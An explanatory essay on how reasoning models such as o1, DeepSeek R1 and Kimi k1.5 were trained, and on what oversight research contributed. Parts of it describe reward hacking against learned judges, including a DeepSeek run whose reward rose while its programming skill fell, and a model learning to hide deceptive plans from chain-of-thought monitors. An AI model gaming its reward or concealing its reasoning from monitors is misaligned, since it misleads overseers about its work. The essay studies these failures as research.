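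Programming questions need a third system, a sandbox that runs the model's code safely. Moonshot cut the time to start an isolated container from 0.12 to 0.04 seconds, and raised the number that a 16-core machine could start per second from 27 to 120. A batch of 512 programs with 50 tests each would need 25,600 containers if every test ran in its own. One such machine would take about 16 minutes to start them at the old rate and under four minutes at the new one.

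DeepSeek worked on the same bottlenecks. It ran the answer checks while other processing continued, and had the model draft several tokens at once to shorten the wait for the longest solutions. It also packed solutions of different lengths together to waste less computation. R1-Zero's training took 198 hours on 512 H800 processors, or a little over a minute per update step. Excluding pretraining, DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000 for R1-Zero and $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour.

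Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. It multiplied the model's AIME score by five, but we can't divide the credit in proportion to the computation, because the same training on a weak base model might have achieved almost nothing, as DeepSeek's first attempts did.

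Neither company measured what its engineering contributed by training a model without it, but tests by Khatri and colleagues give some idea. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and estimated the success rate it would approach with unlimited training. Letting the sampling processors work continuously while others updated the model barely changed this limit but made the model approach it much faster.

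Numerical precision had a more surprising effect. The sampling and training programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio that the learning rule depends on. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The fix made little difference to the same model in the final recipe, which used a different learning rule. A run can therefore fail because of the software rather than the idea, which is another reason for caution about DeepSeek's negative results with process reward models and tree search.

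### A larger model or a longer solution?

Moonshot tested whether longer reasoning could make up for a smaller model. It trained two models of different sizes on the same data and recorded accuracy and average solution length throughout. The larger model was more accurate at first, but the smaller one could reach comparable accuracy by writing longer solutions.

The larger model usually got more out of each extra token. The table gives the slopes of Moonshot's trend lines, converted into percentage points per 1,000 additional tokens:

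| Benchmark | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Omni-MATH (500 problems) | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| AIMO 2024 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The smaller model gained slightly more on MATH, the easiest of the four benchmarks, probably because the larger one had less left to improve. Moonshot concludes that training a large model to write long solutions gives the best results, but that a small model trained to do the same may be the better choice on a limited budget.

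The slopes don't show how much of the accuracy comes from length, because accuracy and length both rose during training and a model may also have learned better methods at the same time. Khatri and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by changing the length limit. Raising it from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher final score.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or sharpen it?

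If a base model already solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning may simply make that success more common. Researchers call this *sharpening*. They test for it by comparing the model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, before and after training. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The following invented example has two problems. Training makes the model much better at one and causes it to lose the other:

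| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems given enough attempts.

The best-known study of this question is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) summarizes the study as finding that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but that the advantage shrinks as the number of attempts rises to values such as 128. Yang Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model limits what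 the trained model can do.

A later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), examines how a model could lose the ability to solve problems it used to solve, and traces the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, at least one of 256 attempts will be right in 92% of cases. But most groups of 16 training samples will contain no right answer, so training does nothing to preserve the rare solution while updates from other problems change the model. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost some of these solutions, while a variant that kept the model close to its base on the risky problems preserved them.

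*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model that mixes several strategies and uses the same mix for every problem. Once the model's strategies are specialized, every update that raises average pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. For example, if one strategy suits algebra and another suits geometry, using the first more often raises the algebra score but leaves less probability for the second, so the success rate falls on some geometry problems. A real model can learn to choose its strategy after reading the problem, so it may avoid at least part of this loss.

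Large values of k are also a questionable measure of ability when only the final answer is checked. On the AIME, 256 blind guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right answer, so a base model may "solve" some problems by luck. On other problems, the right answer may be so rare among hundreds of wrong ones that a user without an answer key could never pick it out.

### When the reward carries no information

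Rulin Shao and colleagues provided a different kind of evidence for the sharpening view in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They found that rewards with little or no connection to correctness could still raise some models' scores.

Gains from random rewards are hard to explain if the reward is what teaches a model to reason. Random rewards give right and wrong solutions the same weight on average, so the basic update pushes the model in no particular direction. Any consistent gain must come from side effects of the training method, such as clipping, which can strengthen behaviors the model already has.

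Zhang, Neubig and Yue note that Qwen models respond much better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do. They attribute this to *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more specialized text. In one study they cite, Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning performed about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. If a Qwen model scores higher after training with a new reward, that is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the reward.

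### Separating the stages of training

Companies rarely know exactly what their base models learned from the web, which makes it hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by generating their own pretraining data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of varying difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

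On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as the sharpening view predicts. On longer problems, training could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%. This worked best when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. The improvement carried over to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed.

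The researchers conclude that the two sides of the debate had studied different situations. Studies that found only sharpening had mostly tested mathematics and programming that pretraining already covered well, while those that found new abilities had often used artificial tasks that were rare in pretraining. This explanation is convincing but limited by its evidence, which comes from tiny models trained only on arithmetic problems.

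A second experiment tested how much the model must learn in pretraining. The researchers pretrained models on problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied how many simple problems they included from another setting, such as teachers in a school. With none or 0.1% from the second setting, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve harder problems there. With 1% it could, even though those simple problems had only two operations each. The model needed the basic pieces from pretraining but could learn to combine them during reinforcement learning.

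The researchers also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt score on problems just beyond the pretraining range, but the hardest problems needed a larger share of reinforcement learning.

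### Changing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a trained model departs from its base model while it writes. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. The training raised the model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. At every step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they let the base model continue.

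The base and trained models chose different tokens at only about 4% of positions, but substituting the trained model's choices there raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The base model would therefore also write much of the trained model's reasoning if steered at the right points.

Some of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually started with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. This resembles the effect of the prompt "Let's think step by step". The later replacements added another 5.2 points, and fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" couldn't reproduce that gain.

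The experiment also tested literal sharpening, which makes likely text more likely without any training. The method raises the probability of each text to the fourth power and rescales. If a model takes one approach 60% of the time and another 40%, sharpening changes the split to about 84% and 16%. On the AIME, it did no better overall than taking the most likely token each time. Reinforcement learning must therefore have done more than make the base model's likely outputs more likely.

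The mixed system also solved more of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, 67.5% compared with 61.4% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. At least for this model, then, much of the loss of variety isn't necessary for better single answers. The method is useful for diagnosis but isn't a practical replacement, because it runs two models at once and needs the trained one to supply the 4%.

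### How the gains grow with computation

If reinforcement learning could go on adding ability indefinitely, the base model would matter less and less. Khatri and colleagues studied how far the gains go, using more than 400,000 processor-hours in total. They found that the success rate R on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C is the computation used, C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 2. It reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% with three times as much computation, which leaves only 4 percentage points to gain.

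The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on their 8-billion-parameter model, and it accurately predicted the second half. Some details that researchers argue about, such as whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling. The loss function and batch size could change the ceiling itself.

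The base model could also affect the result. The researchers applied the same recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It surpassed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation, and its estimated performance ceiling was much higher.

The curve describes one base model learning from one set of questions, so a plateau doesn't prove that the model can't improve further. ProRL, which Khatri and colleagues discuss, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL reports that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and rivaled larger models on some benchmarks.

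## What remains of oversight research in the recipes?

The recipes keep much of the training pipeline that oversight researchers developed, including reward models for requests that have no right answer. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek and Moonshot compared each answer with a known one instead of using a model trained to judge whether it looked correct. Oversight researchers had measured how such trained judges fail when another model is optimized against them, and DeepSeek cites that work when explaining its disappointing results with process reward models. Developers have since gone back to trained judges for proofs and open-ended tasks, where they have no known answers to compare against.

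### From choosing answers to training on them

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models on grade-school math and extrapolated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, to solve 80% of the problems through fine-tuning alone. They blamed this partly on the fact that a model writing one token after another had no way to correct its own errors, so a single bad step could ruin a solution.

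Their remedy was to have a generator model make many attempts and a verifier choose among them. They fine-tuned the generator for only two passes through the training problems, because its solutions became less varied after that. They trained the verifier to predict whether the answer was right and also to continue the text. It then chose among 100 solutions to each test problem.

The generator and verifier, with 6 billion parameters each, together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. OpenAI reported in its announcement that its system scored 55% on a set of these problems, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

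The verifier also sometimes ranked wrong solutions highly, a weakness that became important later. Accuracy rose as the system sampled more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then fell because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions helped. Small verifiers also worked surprisingly well with large generators, which led the researchers to suspect that verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

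R1's training uses the same raw material as the 2021 verifier method. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on combining verifiers with self-training, lists this material as problems, sampled solutions and right-or-wrong labels. The 2021 method used the labels to train a second model to recognize good solutions, while R1's training uses them to directly change the model that writes the solutions. Both methods learn from wrong solutions as well as right ones.

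Without a verifier, no second model checks R1's answer when a user asks a new question, so R1 has to find its own mistakes in its chain of thought. R1 also learns from one score for the whole solution, whereas the verifier scored every token. But a developer runs reinforcement learning only once, while re-ranking requires many solutions to every question.

### How much does sampling add?

The majority-voting results show that extra samples give little help to a model that doesn't reason at length. The table combines AIME 2024 scores from *DeepSeek-R1* with those OpenAI published for o1 and o1-preview. DeepSeek distilled the two small Qwen models from R1.

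| Model | One sample | Majority of 64 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% | 10.7 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |

Voting raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, and even with 64 samples it stayed far below R1's score with a single answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also lacked R1's kind of training, gained more but still solved only about a quarter of the problems. The small distilled models, which had learned to reason at length but did so unreliably, gained the most. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, so it helps a model that is often right much more than one that is usually wrong.

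On DeepSeek's set of 2024 contest problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with one sample and R1 solved 61.8%. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek found that voting among sixteen GPT-4o samples barely improved the result, even though they use more tokens than one R1 solution.

These figures are weaker evidence against verifiers than against voting. A good verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once among 64, and o1's learned scoring function did better than voting. But no verifier can choose a solution the model never wrote, and DeepSeek doesn't report how often at least one of GPT-4o's 64 answers was right.

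### What the recipes inherited

The clearest remnant of oversight research is the pipeline behind InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, then used PPO to raise the model's reward. DeepSeek describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the conventional approach and cites InstructGPT for it.

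R1-Zero is a stripped-down version of this pipeline. Wang and colleagues explain that the usual method keeps four models in memory: the policy, a reference copy, the reward model and the value function. R1-Zero needed only the first two. DeepSeek also skipped the human examples, arguing that they often leave out steps such as reflection and checking.

For the finished R1, DeepSeek restored most of what it had removed. To train the helpfulness model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order each time, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough average preference. It trained the harmlessness model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The method comes from research on human feedback, but for helpfulness a language model compared the answers instead of people.

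Only R1's final training stage used these reward models. That stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of everyday requests, from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 75.6% to 92.3%. Its score on AIME, a math exam, rose by less than two points. The stage also included more training on checked answers, but that was probably not the main cause of the gains, because the earlier stage focused on reasoning had raised the AlpacaEval score by only about six points and lowered the ArenaHard score.

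The ArenaHard result calls for some caution because DeepSeek used that test's own judging prompt to create the preference pairs. But R1 also did well with human voters, tying for first place with o1 and a Google model in January 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. That ranking was adjusted for length and style.

Moonshot's answer checker for mathematics also draws on oversight research. The first version followed InstructGPT's reward model. For the version that reasons before giving a verdict, *Kimi k1.5* cites 2024 work by Ankner and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues. McAleese's group at OpenAI had trained a *critic model*, which describes the problems it finds in another model's code, to help people catch bugs they would otherwise miss.

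Unlike a critic, Moonshot's checker had the reference answer. Still, it became more accurate when it reasoned first, which is the best evidence in either recipe that an idea from oversight research improved the reasoning rewards themselves. Moonshot doesn't report, however, how k1.5 would have done with the weaker checker.

### What happens when a model optimizes against a judge

Oversight research also provided a warning about optimizing against learned reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model is optimized to score highly on an imperfect reward model. The work was explicitly about safety, since the researchers wanted to predict how far a developer could safely take this optimization. Schulman and Hilton had also worked on the 2021 verifier paper.

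"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the true, or "gold", reward, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. The paper used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. It then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

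The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold reward R followed these formulas:

Re-ranking: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The first term is the benefit of following the proxy, and the second is the growing harm from its errors.

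For re-ranking, the distance depends only on the number of samples N, because d² = log N − (N − 1)/N. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward is 1.18 with 100 samples, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall with their verifier. The decline is gentle because even a large increase in samples adds little distance.

In reinforcement learning, each update starts where the last one ended, so a long run can move the model much further from its starting point. Reinforcement learning also has to move the model further to achieve the same improvement, but when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, it eventually reached a higher gold reward. The danger is that a developer can keep training long after the gold reward peaks, because the proxy score doesn't show that the answers are getting worse.

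Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. In their example of how a judge goes wrong, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the judge may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

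DeepSeek took similar precautions with its preference rewards. Besides limiting these rewards to the end of training, it matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data. It also published an example of what it was trying to avoid, a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but the drop could also mean that training for helpfulness displaced some programming skill, since the reward model wasn't meant to judge contest programs.

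Removing the reward model doesn't by itself remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears when developers train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Answer checkers are safer mainly because their verdicts closely match what the developer wants, although a model can still exploit them by guessing.

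### Does a warning count as a contribution?

The argument for crediting oversight research is that knowing what to avoid can save a great deal of work. DeepSeek cites Gao and colleagues for its claim that a process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking. Moonshot cites two other papers on reward hacking, by Everitt and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, when it explains how it chose training questions. A developer who took these papers seriously would have had reason to look for rewards that a model can't easily exploit, and the rewards in both recipes fit that description quite well.

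The counterargument is that both companies could have learned this without the papers. DeepSeek says it decided against trained reward models in R1-Zero because of its own observations, and it had used such a model with GRPO in early 2024. Checking against known answers also took less compute and was more accurate than using a trained judge, which was reason enough to do it even if nobody had heard of reward hacking. Earlier projects such as ReFT had used known answers for that reason.

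DeepSeek also cites Gao and colleagues for more than their research established. They studied models of human preference, not judges of mathematical steps, and found that better reward models could withstand more optimization. Their results support carefully limiting the use of trained judges, but don't show that such judges must fail.

The warning probably deserves some credit for how DeepSeek and Moonshot designed their rewards, but less than a method they adopted would. Its influence is clearest in the precautions DeepSeek took in R1's general training, where it had no answer key and still needed a trained reward model.

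### Supervising the reasoning or reading it

The main rewards in both recipes depend on the result, so a chain of thought can earn full reward for a right answer even if it contains a plan that no user would accept. This sets aside the earlier hope of making models safer by rewarding reasoning that people approve of.

When OpenAI announced o1, it said it might one day monitor chains of thought for signs that a model was manipulating the user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI couldn't train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. If a developer punishes a model for writing down a plan to deceive someone, the model may learn to stop writing the plan while still carrying it out.

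Two goals of oversight research, supervising a model's reasoning and monitoring it, therefore conflict. Supervising the reasoning during training may make it look better, but then a monitor has less reason to trust it. Rewards based only on results avoid the pressure to make the reasoning look better, but they don't guarantee that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

OpenAI taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and credited this with making the model harder to trick. On a set of difficult prompts, including attempts to get around the rules, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't explain how it taught the model to reason about the rules without also training it to write compliant thoughts.

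DeepSeek, by contrast, used a harmlessness model that scored R1's chain of thought as well as the answer. It also warns that the conversational style it gave R1's reasoning may lead users to trust the model too much.

Even with the harmlessness reward, R1's reasoning was less safe than its answers. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1 scored 58% for safety when the grader saw only the final answer and 35% when it also saw the chain of thought, both without DeepSeek's external filter. DeepSeek attributes these low scores largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Even so, a user or monitor who read only the answers would have missed a good deal of what the grader objected to.

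### Where there is no answer key

Answer checkers do not cover much of what people want from AI. DeepSeek found that a language model could reliably compare short answers with a reference, but did this less well for long or open-ended writing. It therefore relied on human-supervised examples for such tasks and applied only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It described large-scale training without a reliable reward as an open challenge, and Moonshot called for more advanced verification models.

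DeepSeek had excluded trained verifiers from R1's training, but it returned to them for proofs. In November 2025 it released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A verifier reads each proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek trained the verifier on proofs that experts had graded, then used its scores as rewards for the proof-writing model.

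A verifier trained this way could give the right score while inventing faults. DeepSeek therefore trained another judge to check whether the faults were real, and rewarded the verifier for passing that check. It also rewarded the proof writer for assessing its own work honestly. As training went on, DeepSeek kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to grade. In its R1 report, it had said that such retraining takes extra resources and complicates the training process.

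DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. With a lot of computation at answer time, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The verifier was thus useful both in training and in choosing among finished proofs. These results also weaken DeepSeek's earlier claim that reward hacking makes trained judges of reasoning impractical, though this verifier judged complete proofs rather than each step of a hidden chain of thought.

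For open-ended questions, some developers now split the judgment of an answer into smaller judgments. A *rubric* for a medical question might include items for naming the likely cause, mentioning a dangerous side effect and telling the patient when to seek help. A language model checks each item, and the combined result becomes the reward. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, their best method scored more than 25% higher, in relative terms, than training with a single overall rating.

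Moonshot used a related method for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The model compares its own answers to open-ended requests using a set of rubrics, and its preferences supply the reward. To keep the model's judgments from drifting, Moonshot continues to train it as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, much as Cobbe and colleagues used known answers to train their verifier.

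## Would reasoning models have appeared without one of these lines?

Reasoning models would probably have appeared without any one of these lines except pretraining. They would probably have arrived at about the same time without research on verifiers and step rewards, and might have come up to a year or so later without research on human feedback or games. Without the base models of 2023 and 2024, the training would have had too little ability to build on. The recipes alone can't support these inferences. Better evidence comes from the order of events around o1 and from what other developers did afterwards.

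### What a finished recipe leaves out

A recipe lists the parts a developer kept, but not how the developer learned which parts to try or which tools it used early and then dropped. In his December 2024 essay for Interconnects, Lambert suggested that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples for o1, although he didn't expect it to use them at scale. If he was right, a full description of o1's main training run could mention only outcome rewards, and readers would wrongly conclude that process reward models had contributed nothing.

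Failures are even harder to assess. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek's failed attempts at process reward models and tree search took a week or half a year, or whether the team later used anything it learned from them. OpenAI has commercial reasons to disclose even less. Companies also tend to publish recipes that worked, so we can't tell from three successes how often other groups tried the same simple method and failed.

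The three laboratories may not count as three independent observations. If DeepSeek and Moonshot were following OpenAI, R1 and k1.5 show what is enough to build a reasoning model once someone has demonstrated that such models work. Evidence of what the first one required would then have to come from o1, the least documented of the three.

### From o1-preview to R1 and k1.5

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
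| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| November 2024 | AI2 releases Tülu 3, trained partly on checkable answers |
| By 4 December 2024 | Four rivals are out: DeepSeek R1 Lite, Qwen QwQ, Fireworks F1 and Nous Forge |
| 4 December 2024 | Lambert argues that OpenAI trained o1 with outcome rewards and no tree search |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI issues the o1 system card |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, built on the same base model as R1 |
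| 20 December 2024 | Lambert describes OpenAI's o3 as a step change as influential as GPT-4 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the R1 and k1.5 reports |

The first rivals appeared within 83 days, and the two detailed recipes appeared after 130. In early December, Lambert still considered OpenAI's model the most robust by far.

DeepSeek and Moonshot published within hours of each other, but a company can choose its publication date, so the timing is weak evidence that the two teams finished their work at the same time. Labenz said in *Emergency Pod*, a podcast recorded that week, that the timing reminded him of OpenAI and Google racing to pre-empt each other's launches, though he didn't know whether that was the reason.

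### Did they converge or imitate?

Much of the method was public before o1. In January 2024, ReFT trained models by rewarding correct answers, and in February DeepSeek published GRPO.

Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, also had a similar idea around the start of 2024. Asked about the shortage of training data in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he said that models could generate their own data fairly easily for limited problems such as mathematics and programming, but that nobody had a complete solution for general problems. He expected that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would go to data it had generated itself, and that a developer might use ten times as much computation to generate text as to do the training that followed.

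That was a good forecast. AI2's Olmo 3 reasoning model, released in November 2025, used 5 to 14 times as much computation for generating solutions as for learning from them, according to *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course on post-training. But Yang didn't mention rewarding correct answers or letting a model reason at length. He wanted models to handle long texts mainly so that products could remember their users. So Moonshot seems to have had some of the ideas behind k1.5 before o1, and a technical strategy that happened to suit k1.5, but the interview doesn't show that the company had the recipe.

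The first evidence for imitation is the timing. Researchers had known how to train on checked answers since 2022 without producing anything like o1, but at least four rivals appeared within twelve weeks of its release. Shortly after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" but extremely hard to try something new and risky, according to *Uncomfortably close*, an article on Chinese AI. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, and he was writing before R1 came out.

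OpenAI had also revealed more than it may have intended. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* notes that members of the team had confirmed they used reinforcement learning. OpenAI added that a model trained this way could do even better than one trained on reasoning written by people. Competitors learned from this that they didn't need to hire experts to write out their reasoning.

Architect's *Why Long CoT and In‑Context RL Are the Next Frontier for LLMs* shows how much a reader could work out from such hints. The article starts from the observation that o1 visibly makes mistakes, writes "but, wait…" and tries again. It adds advice from two OpenAI researchers, Noam Brown and Hyung Won Chung, to let a model search for itself rather than impose a fixed structure on its reasoning. Because rewards for intermediate steps are hard to estimate, the article proposes a positive reward for any solution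 that ends correctly and a negative one for any that doesn't. The developer can then train the model with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. This is very nearly the k1.5 recipe. However, the article cites a post from January 2025, so hindsight may have made the reasoning look more direct than it was.

Some groups copied o1 more literally by sending it hard problems through OpenAI's paid interface and training their own models on its responses. DeepSeek's pretraining text was collected too early to include them.

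The timing fits either explanation, because base models were improving everywhere. If several companies' models became good enough in 2024, their reasoning models would have appeared close together whether or not the companies were watching OpenAI. Evidence of what DeepSeek and Moonshot were doing in the summer of 2024 would distinguish between the explanations. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B doesn't help, since it may have come after o1's release.

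Most likely, DeepSeek and Moonshot already had most of the parts, and o1 led them to commit people and computing power to long reasoning. Others could certainly have got the behaviour too, since AI2's overlong Tülu 3 run had produced self-checking in far smaller models than V3. Somebody would probably have followed up a result like that within a year, even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

Imitation also has a drawback for the imitator. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek the View from China*, report on a private session that a Chinese venture capital firm held for dozens of researchers, investors and industry insiders six days after R1's release. Some participants worried that a team that reproduces another's approach never faces the hardest technical problems itself and may be stuck when the next approach arrives.

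### Did later developers keep the same recipe?

Lambert's lecture covers reasoning models up to April 2026. He helped build two of them, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so he is a participant as well as an observer. The main features of eight later recipes are:

| Model and developer | Released | Main source of the training signal | Notable change from R1 and k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (open research project) | February 2025 | Answers checked by simple rules | PPO instead of GRPO, with no penalty for drifting |
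| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Several stages similar to R1's, for the large models | Small models learn from a larger one's token probabilities |
| Magistral (Mistral) | 2025 | Checked answers, with extra rewards for format and consistent language | No penalty for drifting, and more room for unlikely tokens to gain probability |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Checkable tasks, preferences and self-critique | The model judges its own open-ended answers |
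| Olmo 3 Think (AI2) | November 2025 | Solutions that pass or fail a check | Replaces groups in which every solution passes or every solution fails |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | R1's recipe, extended to agents | Reasoning while using tools |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | December 2025 | Checked results in many environments | A further stage of learning from human feedback |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | December 2025 | Specialist teacher models | A reward for every token |

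Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced the core of the method 29 days after R1, with public code and data. It used PPO with a value function and λ set to 1, so leaving out the value function, as R1 did, was convenient but not necessary for success.

Developers also converged on ways to avoid wasting training on uninformative questions. Lambert lists seven developers that sampled several solutions to each question before training and kept the questions the model solved roughly 20–80% of the time. At a 20% success rate, only about 3% of groups of 16 solutions are all right or all wrong and so offer no useful comparison, far fewer than for questions the model rarely solves.

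Lambert doesn't mention tree search or a process reward model trained on labelled steps when he describes these recipes. A lecture can leave things out, so this is weaker evidence than the developers' own reports would be. But he would probably have mentioned a technique that had become central to several of the recipes.

Developers returned to trained judges as they moved beyond questions with an answer key. In the Kimi K2 report, which the Chinese site 52nlp republished as *KIMI K2 技术报告英中对照版* (2025), Moonshot explains that examples of planning and tool use over many steps are rare in ordinary text and expensive to produce, so it wanted a general form of reinforcement learning that could also use preferences and self-critique. Lambert says that current training mixes checked answers with rubrics and other rewards, and now rarely keeps them cleanly separate.

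The other break concerns step rewards. Xiaomi first trained a specialist teacher for each field, such as mathematics, programming or search, and then trained a single student, rewarding each token it wrote based on the teachers. In a simple version, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's. Suppose the student has written "4 ×" in the cookie problem. It gives "12" a probability of 0.5 and "2" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Writing "12" then earns log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and "2" earns log(0.9/0.4) = +0.8.

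The student matched the best teacher in every field, while training with a single score for each solution levelled off. Dense rewards can therefore work in a large modern recipe. This method needs no labelled steps and no model trained to judge correctness, but it needs a teacher that can already solve the problems. Somebody has to train that teacher by other means, so this method could not have produced the first reasoning model.

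A smaller reversal involves the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Many developers dropped it when training models on mathematics because checked answers are hard to exploit. Some have begun using it again to train agents, whose tasks are long and whose attempts often come from an older version of the model. Lambert cites Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, as an example.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved to long tasks that involve using tools. Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking, released in April, still combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Nvidia published the data and recipes for Nemotron 3 Super. Lambert says it is an open question whether agents will eventually need a fundamentally different recipe.

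### Removing one line at a time

The delays in this table are guesses at how much later a model like o1 or R1 would have appeared if all the researchers in one line of research had worked on something unrelated. The width of each range matters as much as its middle.

| Line removed | What would have been missing | Who could have supplied it | Guess at the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
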